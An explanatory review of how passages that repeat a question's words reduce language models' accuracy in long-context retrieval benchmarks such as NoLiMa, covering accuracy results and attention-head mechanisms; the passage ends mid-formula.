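# Lexically similar distractors in long-context retrieval: how passages that repeat the question's words draw attention from the right answer

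## The retrieval task and the terms needed to follow it

A lexically similar distractor is a passage that repeats words from a question without answering it. Large language models process a document and a question as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generate an answer from it. Many models now accept between 128,000 and a million tokens at once, and much of their usefulness depends on finding one relevant sentence among thousands of irrelevant ones. They do this well when the relevant sentence uses the same words as the question, but their accuracy drops when it is worded differently and the document also contains a lexically similar distractor.

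One small example contains all the parts. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, built a retrieval test out of sentences like these:

- the needle: "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House."
- the question: "Which character has been to Dresden?"
- the distractor: "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper."

The answer is Yuki, who lives next to the Semper Opera House. The opera house is in Dresden, so Yuki has been to the city. The newspaper sentence names Dresden but no character.

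### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The needle is the one passage in the context that answers the question, and the haystack is the long text around it. Both names come from a test that Greg Kamradt published in 2023. He inserted a sentence into a long run of Paul Graham's essays, asked the model about it, and repeated the trial with longer haystacks and with the sentence at different depths. The slide *LLM Context Length Testing* shows the results for the 128,000-token version of GPT-4 as a grid of document depth against context length. According to Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) in *BABILong*, the default setup used GPT-3.5 to grade each answer on a scale of 1 to 10 and kept the same needle at every depth and length.

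*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 17 long-context models. The models were almost perfectly accurate on the plain needle test, but almost all of them became much less accurate on harder tasks as the context grew.

The wording of the original needle and question partly explains the high scores. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) prints both. The needle begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" and then recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. The question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Every word of the question except "What" appears in the needle, and the answer comes directly after those nine words. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) calls this arrangement forward retrieval and argues that it may make the search easier. A model could pass by finding where the question's words recur and copying what follows.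 A perfect score on this pair would not show whether a model had done this.

### Literal matches and latent associations

A literal match is a word or phrase that occurs in both the question and a passage, as "San Francisco" does above. The Dresden question and needle share only the word "to", which is too common in any book to help locate the needle. They are linked instead by a latent association, a connection between question and needle that relies on knowledge or common sense rather than shared words.

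The difficulty is finding the needle, because it shares no word with the question that would lead a model to it. Once a model has found the needle, it only has to copy out the answer, Yuki.

Modarressi and colleagues count the steps in an association as hops. Linking the Semper Opera House to Dresden takes one hop. With the same needle, the question "Which character has been to the state of Saxony?" takes two, because it also requires the fact that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles rely more on common sense than on geography. In one, a character mentions that he has been vegan for years, and the question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. The full set has 58 question-needle pairs.

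The team took care to keep other cues out. Each landmark or place had to point to one answer, so Cambridge could not serve as a clue to the United Kingdom, since there are Cambridges elsewhere. The team assembled the haystacks from short snippets of ten books and cleaned them in two rounds. First, an embedding model (a program that turns words into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together) searched for words resembling the question's keyword, and the team deleted sentences containing the words they judged too similar. Then a language model searched the text in small chunks for possible answers, and the team reviewed what it flagged. An ordinary NoLiMa haystack should therefore contain neither the word Dresden nor anyone else who has visited the city, whereas the newspaper sentence deliberately puts the word back.

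Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report that tested 18 models on long inputs, raises a fair objection to NoLiMa's design. By its count, 72.4% of the benchmark's pairs require outside knowledge, so NoLiMa tests whether a model knows facts such as the opera house's location as well as whether it can search without shared words. But most models answer the same pairs correctly when the haystack is only a few hundred tokens long, so missing knowledge can't be the main cause of failures at greater length. A fact the model knows may still become harder to use when the input is long.

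Researchers still use these needles. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) places some of the common-sense ones in haystacks of up to a million characters. It requires models to cite the needle along with the answer, because a name alone doesn't show whether the model found the passage.

### How often questions share words with their answers

Modarressi and colleagues measured the overlap in several benchmarks to see how unusual their own pairs were. They used the precision variant of ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores. This variant measures the share of the question's tokens that also occur in the relevant text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. By a hand count, the San Francisco question scores nine out of ten on ROUGE-1, and the Dresden question scores one out of six.

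| Test | Text compared with the question | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original needle test | Needle | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| RULER, question answering | Relevant document | 0.809 | 0.437 |
| RULER, single needle | Needle | 0.571 | 0.461 |
| BABILong, without background text | Needle | 0.553 | 0.238 |
| NoLiMa | Needle | 0.069 | 0.002 |

The figure for RULER's question-answering task is the most informative, because that task doesn't use a needle template. Hsieh and colleagues took questions from existing reading-comprehension collections such as SQuAD and placed the paragraph with the answer among other paragraphs from the same collection. The overlap is still high, because people who write questions about a paragraph tend to reuse its words.

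BABILong is lower in the table, although its questions also share key words with the facts needed to answer them. Kuratov and colleagues hid short facts such as "Mary traveled to the office" in the text of books and asked questions such as "Where is Mary?", which repeats the name. For some of the harder questions, one of the necessary facts lacks the question's key word. To answer "Where is the milk?", a system needs both "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway", but the second sentence does not mention milk. When Kuratov and colleagues used a separate search program to fetch relevant sentences for the model, the program could find the first fact and miss the second, which was not similar enough to the question.

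The scores need some caution because ROUGE treats every word alike. A long document will contain most of the common words in any question, which raises the score without helping the model much to find the answer. RULER's single needle scores only 0.571 even though its question names the key phrase exactly, because the question also includes padding, such as "mentioned in the provided text", that the needle lacks. The weakness is clearest in the running example, where the needle and the newspaper distractor score the same because each shares one word in six with the question, although the needle's shared word is "to" and the distractor's is "Dresden".

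### What an attention head does

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and update the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token to another. These heads determine whether "Dresden" counts for more than "to" when a passage shares both words with the question.

A head computes a query from the vector at the current position. The query is roughly a specification of what to look for. The head also computes a key and a value from the vector of each token it can draw on. The value is the content that token can pass on. Comparing the query with each key gives an attention score (many papers call it the attention logit), and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which sum to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights,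 so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The result feeds into the vector at the current position.

Because the attention weights sum to one, any weight on "Dresden" in the newspaper sentence leaves less for the opera house. Attention mass is the summed weight on all the tokens of a passage. For example, Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured the mass that the last token of the prompt places on the sentence holding the answer, averaged over eight heads. The margin is the needle's attention score minus a distractor's. Outside researchers can measure these quantities only in models whose parameters are public. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, they can measure only accuracy, which does not show where the attention went.

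Attention in these models also runs in one direction, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. NoLiMa's prompt puts the question after the haystack, so the model has processed the needle before it reaches "Dresden" in the question, and nothing in the question can change the opera house's key. A head can link the opera house directly to the question's "Dresden" only if the landmark's key already carries some trace of its city or the query already carries some trace of the city's landmarks. The repeated word in the newspaper sentence can be matched without such an association, because both occurrences of "Dresden" enter the model as the same token or tokens.

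The order of words inside the needle may matter for the same reason. In "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", the name comes first, so the landmark's vectors can already hold information about Yuki, and a head that finds the landmark can also retrieve the name. NoLiMa includes an inverted version of each template, which here would give "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives." The landmark's vectors cannot hold the name in this version because the name comes later, so the model has to rely on weaker traces of the landmark in the name's vectors. Modarressi and colleagues found that models did worse on the inverted needles and offered this explanation, which they inferred from accuracy. They left the detailed mechanism to further study.

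### Four kinds of distractor

Papers use "distractor" for passages that have little in common except that they are not the needle. Four kinds need separate names, and the running example supplies one of each. (The Frauenkirche is a church in Dresden; the Kiasma museum is in Helsinki.)

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-match distractor | An added passage that repeats a word of the question but offers no answer to it | "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper." |
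| Topical distractor | A passage on the question's subject that does not answer it | "The rebuilt Frauenkirche opened its doors in 2005." |
| Same-format distractor | A passage built on the needle's sentence pattern but about another item | "Actually, Marta lives next to the Kiasma museum." |
| Rival-value distractor | A passage that gives a different answer for the very item asked about | "Actually, Omar lives next to the Semper Opera House." |

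These kinds of distractor are easy to separate here only because the Dresden question and its needle share no distinctive words, so the newspaper sentence resembles only the question and Marta's sentence only the needle. In most tests, a passage that resembles one also resembles the other. RULER has a task in which the needle gives a "magic number" for one phrase and the added sentences give numbers for other phrases. Hsieh and colleagues call these added sentences hard distractors. They are same-format distractors, but they also repeat "special magic" from the question. Chroma defines distractors as passages on the needle's topic that do not quite answer the question, which is the topical kind, but its samples share more than the topic. The question asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gives the best writing tip from a college professor, which also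 shares the sentence pattern and several of the question's words.

Liu separates two of the kinds within a single experiment. The needle has the form "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the competing sentences keep the form. Those about some other noun are same-format distractors, and those that give the river another number are rival-value distractors. (Liu and Hsieh and colleagues call the noun or phrase a "key" and the number a "value". These are words in the text, and have nothing to do with the keys and values inside an attention head.)

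Rival-value distractors create a separate problem because the text then supports more than one answer. If a haystack contains both Yuki's sentence and Omar's, either name answers the question, and Omar is wrong only under the marking scheme. Two codes for one river contradict each other, and the wording doesn't show which is correct. RULER also has a task with several values for one phrase, but that task requires all of them, so the extra sentences count as needles.

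A word-match distractor does not have this ambiguity. The newspaper sentence contains no character's name, so a model cannot take a wrong name from it. If adding the sentence lowers accuracy, it must do so in some way other than supplying a false answer.

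## What happens when a sentence repeating the question's word is added

The newspaper sentence about Dresden contains no name for a model to copy. To test whether such a sentence still lowers accuracy, Modarressi and colleagues ran two models on their benchmark with and without one. Both models lost accuracy in longer texts even without a distractor, so those scores come first.

### Accuracy without the distractor

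Modarressi and colleagues placed each needle in five different haystacks, at 26 evenly spaced positions in each. With 58 question-needle pairs, that makes 7,540 tests at each context length. The lengths double from 250 tokens to 32,000. The researchers prompted for a short answer without explanation and counted it as correct if it contained the right name.

Some models miss a few of the associations even in a short text, so the team compared each model with its own best performance. For each pair, they averaged the accuracy at each of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens and kept the highest average. The model's base score is the mean of these highest averages over all 58 pairs. Its effective length is the longest tested context at which it still scores above 85% of the base score. GPT-4o has a base score of 99.3, so its threshold is 84.4. It scored 89.2 at 8,000 tokens and 81.6 at 16,000, so its effective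 length is 8,000, although it accepts up to 128,000.

| Model | Base score | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 8,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 4,000 |
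| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 | 2,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 94.4 | 90.1 | 86.1 | 79.4 | 68.2 | 57.9 | 48.4 | 2,000 |
| Command R+ | 90.9 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 21.3 | 7.4 | under 1,000 |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models in the main experiment scored less than half their base score. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested in a later round. GPT-4.1 declined least, but its score still fell to 64.7 at 128,000 tokens.

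Effective length can be misleading when two models have different base scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, at every length in the table, but its effective length is twice as long because its lower base score gives it a lower threshold. The same problem affects the distractor results below.

Length alone does not explain the decline. On questions changed to name the needle's own keyword, such as the Semper Opera House, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5 at 32,000 tokens, against 42.7 on the ordinary questions. Models also do better on other benchmarks, whose questions share words with the relevant text. The slightly older Llama 3.1 70B has an effective length of 16,000 tokens on BABILong's first task and 32,000 on RULER, which sets its threshold differently, but 2,000 on NoLiMa.

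In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) also ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark, as a baseline for their own method. It scored 46.0 at 16,000 tokens and 32.7 at 32,000, within three points of the original results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with step-by-step thinking on, scored 55.8 and 45.6 at the same lengths.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones do much better. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reports results for the needles about diet at a million characters, or more than 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 named the right character in all 16 one-hop cases and 15 of the 16 two-hop cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 16 and 13, and the open model GLM-5.2 in only 8 and 4. These results aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because a single answer moves a score by six points and the diet needles make up only two of NoLiMa's five groups.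 They do show that the figures for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B don't indicate how well the best current models perform.

Smaller models can still fail almost completely. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) gave NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano full NoLiMa haystacks of 128,000 tokens, and it answered 1.0% of the questions correctly.

### One added sentence

The distractor test used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. For every question, Modarressi and colleagues filled in one of two templates:

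- "There was an article about [keyword] in the daily newspaper."
- "There was a photo of [keyword] in the daily newspaper."

The second template suits keywords that include a grammatical article, such as "a cappuccino." For a question about who cannot drink a cappuccino, the distractor would mention a photo of a cappuccino. Because the keyword always comes from the question, the distractor can change while the needle stays the same. With Yuki's opera house in the haystack, the distractor mentions an article about Dresden when the question is about Dresden, and one about the state of Saxony when the question is about that state.

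The haystack filter had already removed sentences with words close to "Dresden", so the experiment compares a text that never mentions the city with a text that mentions it once. One more mention could have quite a different effect in a real document about Saxony, where Dresden might come up on every page.

The sentence's position was random within two limits. It had to be at least 20% of the context length away from the needle (200 tokens in a 1,000-token test), so that closeness alone would not cause interference. It also had to fall between the 20% and 80% marks of the context, because models may attend more to the beginning and the end.

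Modarressi and colleagues say that 40% to 60% of the context is available for the distractor, but that is true only when the needle is in the first or last fifth. When the needle is exactly in the middle, the distractor can go only between the 20% and 30% marks or between the 70% and 80% marks, a total of 20% of the context. This probably makes little difference to the averages. But when the needle was in the middle, where models often retrieve worst, the distractor was always closer than the needle to one end of the context.

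| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base score without the distractor | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Threshold (85% of base score) | 84.4 | 82.7 |
| Base score with the distractor | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| Threshold (85% of base score) | 79.7 | 71.7 |

With the distractor, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. Modarressi and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B did even worse.

The paper describes the fall in base scores as slight. That is fair for GPT-4o, which lost 5.5 points, but Llama lost 12.9. Llama's error rate rose from 2.7% to 15.6%, even though the base score counts only the best result from three short lengths for each pair. Its new base score is less than two points above the failure threshold used for it in the test without the distractor.

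Missing knowledge about the Semper Opera House's location can't explain those errors. In a check the team ran while preparing the haystack filter, Llama 3.3 70B spotted the needles in chunks of about 250 tokens 99.8% of the time. That check used a different prompt with worked examples, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

The published averages don't show how the loss was spread over the 58 pairs. A fall of 12.9 points could come from seven or eight pairs going from always right to always wrong, or from small losses on most of them. The first pattern would suggest that particular associations are fragile, perhaps the two-hop ones, and the second that the distractor makes retrieval harder in general.

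If anything, GPT-4o's drop in effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000 understates the change, because each condition has its own threshold and the one with the distractor was lower, at 79.7. Without the distractor, GPT-4o scored 81.6 at 16,000 tokens, which would have passed that lower threshold. Measured against 79.7 in both conditions, its effective length fell from 16,000 tokens to 1,000.

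The thresholds also give a rough idea of the loss at a single length. If the team tested the same lengths as before, an effective length of 1,000 tokens means that GPT-4o scored no more than 79.7 at 2,000 tokens, compared with 98.0 without the distractor. One irrelevant ten-word sentence in a text of about 1,500 words would then have lowered the score by at least 18 points.

Each text contained only one distractor, whatever its length. The newspaper sentence makes up about a twentieth of a 250-token text and less than a two-thousandth of a 32,000-token text. Yet the models' accuracy fell faster with length when the sentence was present, even after Modarressi and colleagues divided each score by the lower base score. The sentence's effect therefore does not seem to depend on its share of the text.

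### What the test leaves open

In the extra errors, the model cannot have copied a name from the newspaper sentence, but it may still have given a wrong name, because the books in the haystack have many other characters. If it missed Yuki's sentence, it might have picked one of those characters more or less at random, or replied that nobody in the text had been to Dresden.

The model may also have found the newspaper sentence and taken the nearest name in the story around it, which would be a copying error after all, but from the next sentence. The team removed passages that suggested a false answer before it added the distractor, and a character who had seemed unconnected with Dresden may seem more connected when the line above mentions an article about the city. The paper gives no breakdown of the wrong answers, which would help to separate these possibilities. Names from beside the distractor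 would mean that the model had been drawn to the wrong place, while refusals or names from all over the text would mean only that it had not found the right one.

The test also lacks a control sentence. For the Dresden question, a natural control would be a sentence about an article on Lisbon in the same newspaper. Comparing the two would show how much of the harm comes from the repeated word and how much from adding any second stray sentence. The needle may be easy to find partly because it doesn't belong in the story. A sentence about a daily newspaper doesn't belong there either, so it could make the needle harder to find even without repeating the question's word.

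The repeated word is still the more likely cause of most of the drop. In all but the shortest tests, the haystack already switches to a new snippet every 250 tokens or less, so one more change of subject should not lower GPT-4o's score by 18 points. But this argument rests only on plausibility, and testing the Lisbon sentence would have settled the question with little extra work.

Modarressi and colleagues attribute the result to attention, arguing that literal matches in the wrong place cause a model to overlook the relevant passage and focus on superficial signals. This explanation fits the scores, but in the distractor test the team measured only whether the right name appeared in the answer, so they inferred the claim about attention from accuracy. With an open model such as Llama 3.3 70B, a researcher could measure the attention mass on the newspaper sentence and on the needle, with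 and without the word "Dresden".

### Similar passages chosen by a search program

Modarressi and colleagues expected the same problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search program fetches passages and a language model then answers from them. Search programs tend to return passages that resemble the question. A passage that answers the question in different words may therefore reach the model alongside others that look more relevant but are not.

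Kinderman and colleagues tested something close to this on NoLiMa. Their method, UNREAL, cuts a long text into chunks of about 140 tokens and ranks them against the question using the language model's own internal states. The model then answers from the top-ranked chunks alone. In one experiment, they always included the chunk with the needle, along with either other retrieved chunks or the same number of random ones. Retrieved chunks lowered the scores more than random chunks did, and the gap widened as the number of chunks grew.

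Both conditions had the same number of chunks, so length can't explain the difference. The random chunks also provide the neutral filler that the newspaper test lacked. However, the experiment is a less direct test of repeated words. If Kinderman and colleagues used the standard filtered haystacks, hardly any of the retrieved chunks can have contained "Dresden", and they must have ranked highly for some other reason, such as a mention of travel or of another city. That makes them closer to topical distractors and suggests a passage can do harm by resembling the question without repeating its most distinctive word.

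UNREAL's own ranking probably supplied the distractors. That ranking comes from the internal states of the same language model that writes the answer. If so, the retrieved chunks would be the ones that this model is most likely to mistake for an answer. Ranking by another model, or by a search program that only counts shared words, might produce a smaller or larger gap.

When Kinderman and colleagues let UNREAL pass on more chunks, without guaranteeing that the needle was among them, accuracy first rose and then fell. More chunks made it more likely that the needle was included, but they also brought in more distractors.

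### When the repeated word is useful

A sentence that repeats the question's word can also help, if it contains information needed to answer the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* includes a two-needle variant of NoLiMa. For the question "Which character cannot eat Brandade?", the first needle is the sentence about the vegan character, and the second defines Brandade as a fish-based dish made with salted cod. The first needle was always in the middle of the haystack, and the second was at one of four depths from the beginning to the end.

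Like the newspaper sentence, the second sentence repeats the question's rarest word, but it also supplies the missing link between the question and the first needle. Adding it seems to have helped at least one model, GLM-5.2, which answered 79% of these questions correctly. With the first needle alone and the same prompt, GLM-5.2 had scored 50% at 10,000 characters, 81% at 20,000 and 25% at a million.

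The comparison has a flaw, though. The second sentence attributes its explanation to a character, and the template uses the same placeholder for that character as for the vegan in the first sentence. If the same name filled both places, a model could answer correctly by finding the word "Brandade" and copying the name beside it, without using the sentence about the vegan. Some of the improvement may then come from literal matching.

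The citations that the prompt required give a partial view of what each model used.

| Model | Cited the first needle | Cited the sentence with the question's word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |

o3-mini cites the second sentence more often. This would fit a model drawn to the sentence by the repeated word, but also one that copied the name from beside "Brandade". GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the reverse. Their results don't rule out an effect on attention, because a model that learned what Brandade is during training can answer without citing the explanation. Citations record what a model reports, so they are a poor substitute for measuring attention.

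In a third variant, the second sentence is false. One example says falafel is made from chickpeas mixed with minced lamb, so a vegan cannot eat it according to the text but can in reality. Another says black coffee is brewed in steamed whole milk. Accuracy generally fell, but by very different amounts across models. GLM-5.2 fell from 79% to 72% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 28% to 8%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept most of their accuracy.

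These errors have little to do with distraction, because the expected answer depends on the false sentence. A model that ignores that sentence may be relying on its prior knowledge about falafel. Unlike the true sentences, the false ones also don't name a character, so some of the drop could come from no longer having a name next to the question's word.

Neither of these 2026 papers repeats the newspaper test, whose results come from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash have stronger long-context scores, but those scores do not show how either model would handle an article about Dresden.

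## How attention heads find a passage by its words or by its meaning

The newspaper test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how one repeated word could keep a model from finding Yuki's sentence. The model's attention heads may help explain this. Researchers study a head by measuring where its attention goes, or by disabling it and seeing what the model can no longer do.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

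Each head has two sets of learned weights with different jobs. The query-key circuit determines where the head reads, because it produces the attention weights. If $q$ is the query at the current position, $k_j$ the key of token $j$ and $d$ the length of these vectors, the attention weight on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

The output-value circuit determines what the head writes. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give the contribution of token $j$ as

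$$o_j = \alpha_j \, W_O v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the token's value, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that converts it into an update to the vector at the current position. The head's output is the sum of these contributions over all tokens.

An attention weight alone therefore doesn't show what a head contributes. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two invented heads that both attend to a landmark in the needle when the answer is "Yuki". The first puts 30% of its attention on the landmark and the second only 8%, so a study that measured attention alone would pick the first. But the first head's output does nothing to favour the name, while the second's makes "Yuki" much more likely.

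The newspaper sentence contains no character's name for a head to write. If it does harm through these heads, the most direct way is for the query-key circuit to draw attention weight to "Dresden".

### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for using a repeated word is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads in different layers that together complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

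*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) sets out the two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at B attends to the token just before it and copies A's identity into B's vector.
2. In a later layer, a head at the second A searches for a token marked as following A. It finds B and writes B as the prediction.

A single layer can't do this, because nothing at B's position matches the second A until the earlier head has copied information about the first A there.

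This mechanism can do much of the retrieval in the original needle test. If a model begins its answer by restating "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", an induction head can copy the next word from the needle, and then the word after that.

An induction head doesn't help with the Dresden question, because "Dresden" doesn't appear earlier in an ordinary NoLiMa haystack. If the newspaper sentence is added, we would expect, based on how induction heads work, that one at "Dresden" in the question would attend to the token after the earlier "Dresden", which is "in". That would draw attention to the newspaper sentence and away from the one about the opera house.

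Olsson and colleagues also claim more broadly that induction heads play a major role in how large models learn from the text in front of them, beyond exact copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this claim some causal support. Its experiments replaced the output of every induction head with zeros while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did far worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. The result shows that models depend on induction heads for patterns they have just seen, although artificial sequences are very different from questions about a book.

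### Retrieval heads and the copy criterion

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from a needle in a long text. While the model generates each token of its answer, they check which token has the head's largest attention weight. The head gets credit if that token is in the needle and is the same as the one the model is generating. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, write the resulting score for one test as

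$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ is the needle. Averaging over many tests gives the head's retrieval score.

*DySCO* (2026) reports that usually fewer than 5% of heads score highly. Wu and colleagues found that disabling other heads at random left performance on the needle test unchanged. Later work measures the needle's margin on retrieval heads, or tries to improve models by rescaling or training these heads.

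The copy criterion tests for a match between the needle and the answer, not between the needle and the question. The San Francisco test has both matches, so a high score there shows that a head copied the words about the sandwich, but not how it found them. NoLiMa removes the match with the question but keeps the match with the answer, since "Yuki" is in the needle and is also what the model must output. A head could therefore still copy the name, however it found it.

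When Gema and colleagues applied the copy criterion to NoLiMa, the best head scored 0.03, down from 0.97 on the original test. They attribute the fall to the criterion, because heads rarely attend to the name itself while the model generates it. The scoring may explain part of the fall. If they still divided by the number of tokens in the needle, a head that copied only a name of one or two tokens from a 12-token needle would score at most 0.17. But 0.03 is well below that, so the heads must mostly be attending to something else.

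### How strongly attention favours exact words

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured the preference for repeated words in ordinary prose across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For each earlier token, Oskin counted how many tokens just before it matched the most recent tokens at the current position, then compared the attention weight on that earlier token with the head's average weight at the same distance.

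Across all heads, a token that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times the average attention weight, rising to 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a longer one. Some heads favored these tokens far more strongly. One in layer 18 gave them 21 times the average weight after a one-token match and 176 times after a two-token match. Restricting the count to tokens at least 65 positions back changed the figures very little.

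If this carries over to questions, the newspaper sentence is a fairly mild distractor. "About Dresden" and "to Dresden" share only the city's name, which is one token or a few, depending on how the model splits it. A sentence containing "been to Dresden" would share a longer run of tokens with the question and should attract more attention weight.

Some of the heads also use more than the length of the match. Oskin selected 16 heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word and whose choice of occurrence best predicted what came next. In about a tenth of the cases where copying from the chosen occurrence gave a prediction, the heads were right and a rule that picked the longest match was wrong. In these cases, the chosen occurrence usually shared no preceding token with the current text, but it often came from the same scene or concerned the same person. Because the longest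 match had failed in all of these cases, they overstate how often heads depart from it, but they do show that a head can use context to choose between occurrences of a repeated word.

These findings concern attention within about 2,000 tokens. Oskin's claim that attention over much longer distances needs an exact word is based mainly on a separate experiment, which measured accuracy. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long text and attached it to a particular word. Three distractors in the same format gave other codes. One version of the question named the word, and the other described what the word referred to without using any of the passage's content words, as "pet" might describe a cat.

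| Model | Distance to a far passage | Correct when the question names the word | Correct when the question describes it | Correct with a description, 1,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 tokens | 72 of 81 | 6 of 81 | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 tokens | 15 of 16 | 7 of 81 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 tokens | 77 of 82 | 0 of 82 | 98.8% |

The models could use the descriptions, since they answered nearly all of those questions correctly when the passage was close. Greater model size helped at middle distances (the 70B model still got 75.3% right at 20,000 tokens) but not at 128,000 tokens.

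Moving the passage closer didn't solve the problem. Oskin took the stored keys and values for the far passage in Mistral-7B and placed them just beyond the most recent 8,192 tokens. The model then answered 24 of 25 questions that named the word but 1 of 25 that described it.

In another test, of when the word match takes place, Oskin hid the passage until the model reached a chosen point in the question, with the same-format distractors present throughout. Mistral-7B answered 75 of 81 questions when the passage became visible just before the word that named it, and none when it became visible just after. In a smaller test with a different setup, the model still answered three or four questions out of eight when the passage appeared late. Both results suggest that much of the matching happens while the model processes the question, before it generates the answer. For the Dresden question,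 that would be when the model processes "Dresden", and a head could also match the newspaper sentence at that point.

These models are older, and the strict version of Oskin's claim does not hold for all current ones. In the diet tests described earlier, GPT-5 found needles by association in texts of more than 200,000 tokens, though under different conditions. Oskin also did not disable any of the heads whose attention was measured, so the link between their preference for repeated words and the failures at long range is an inference.

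### Query-focused retrieval heads

The copy criterion gives no credit to a head that reads one word and writes another. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by attention mass. For each head they add up the weight that a token of the question places on the relevant passage, then average over the question's tokens:

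$$\text{QRscore} = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \; \sum_{j \in \text{passage}} \alpha_{t \to j}$$

In this formula, $q$ is the question, $|q|$ is its number of tokens, and $\alpha_{t \to j}$ is the weight from question token $t$ to passage token $j$. The researchers averaged the score over 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether chat assistants remember long conversations.

Zhang and colleagues then disabled the 32 highest-scoring heads in Llama 3.1 8B, about 3% of the total, and the model failed the original needle test almost completely. Disabling the top 32 heads by the copy criterion did much less damage. The two lists shared only 8 heads, but extending each list to the top 64 raised the overlap to 32.

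However, a query-focused head doesn't necessarily follow meaning, because its score counts all the attention on the right passage, including attention drawn by repeated words. BM25, a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a question, placed 67.5% of the relevant LongMemEval passages in its top ten results, so a head could score well on many of these questions by matching words alone. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the passages by the attention of 16 query-focused heads, the figure rose to 91.8%, so the heads must use something beyond the word overlap that BM25 counts.

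### Scoring a head by what it writes

Gema and colleagues went further and selected heads on NoLiMa, where shared words can't lead to the needle. Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring, measures how much each head pushes the model towards the right name. Just before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. If $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of the correct token $y$, the contribution from reading token $j$ is approximately

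$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot o_j = \alpha_j \, (u_y \cdot W_O v_j)$$

A head therefore needs some attention on a token and an output that favours the answer.

The method then compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$, the contrast is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \; - \; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

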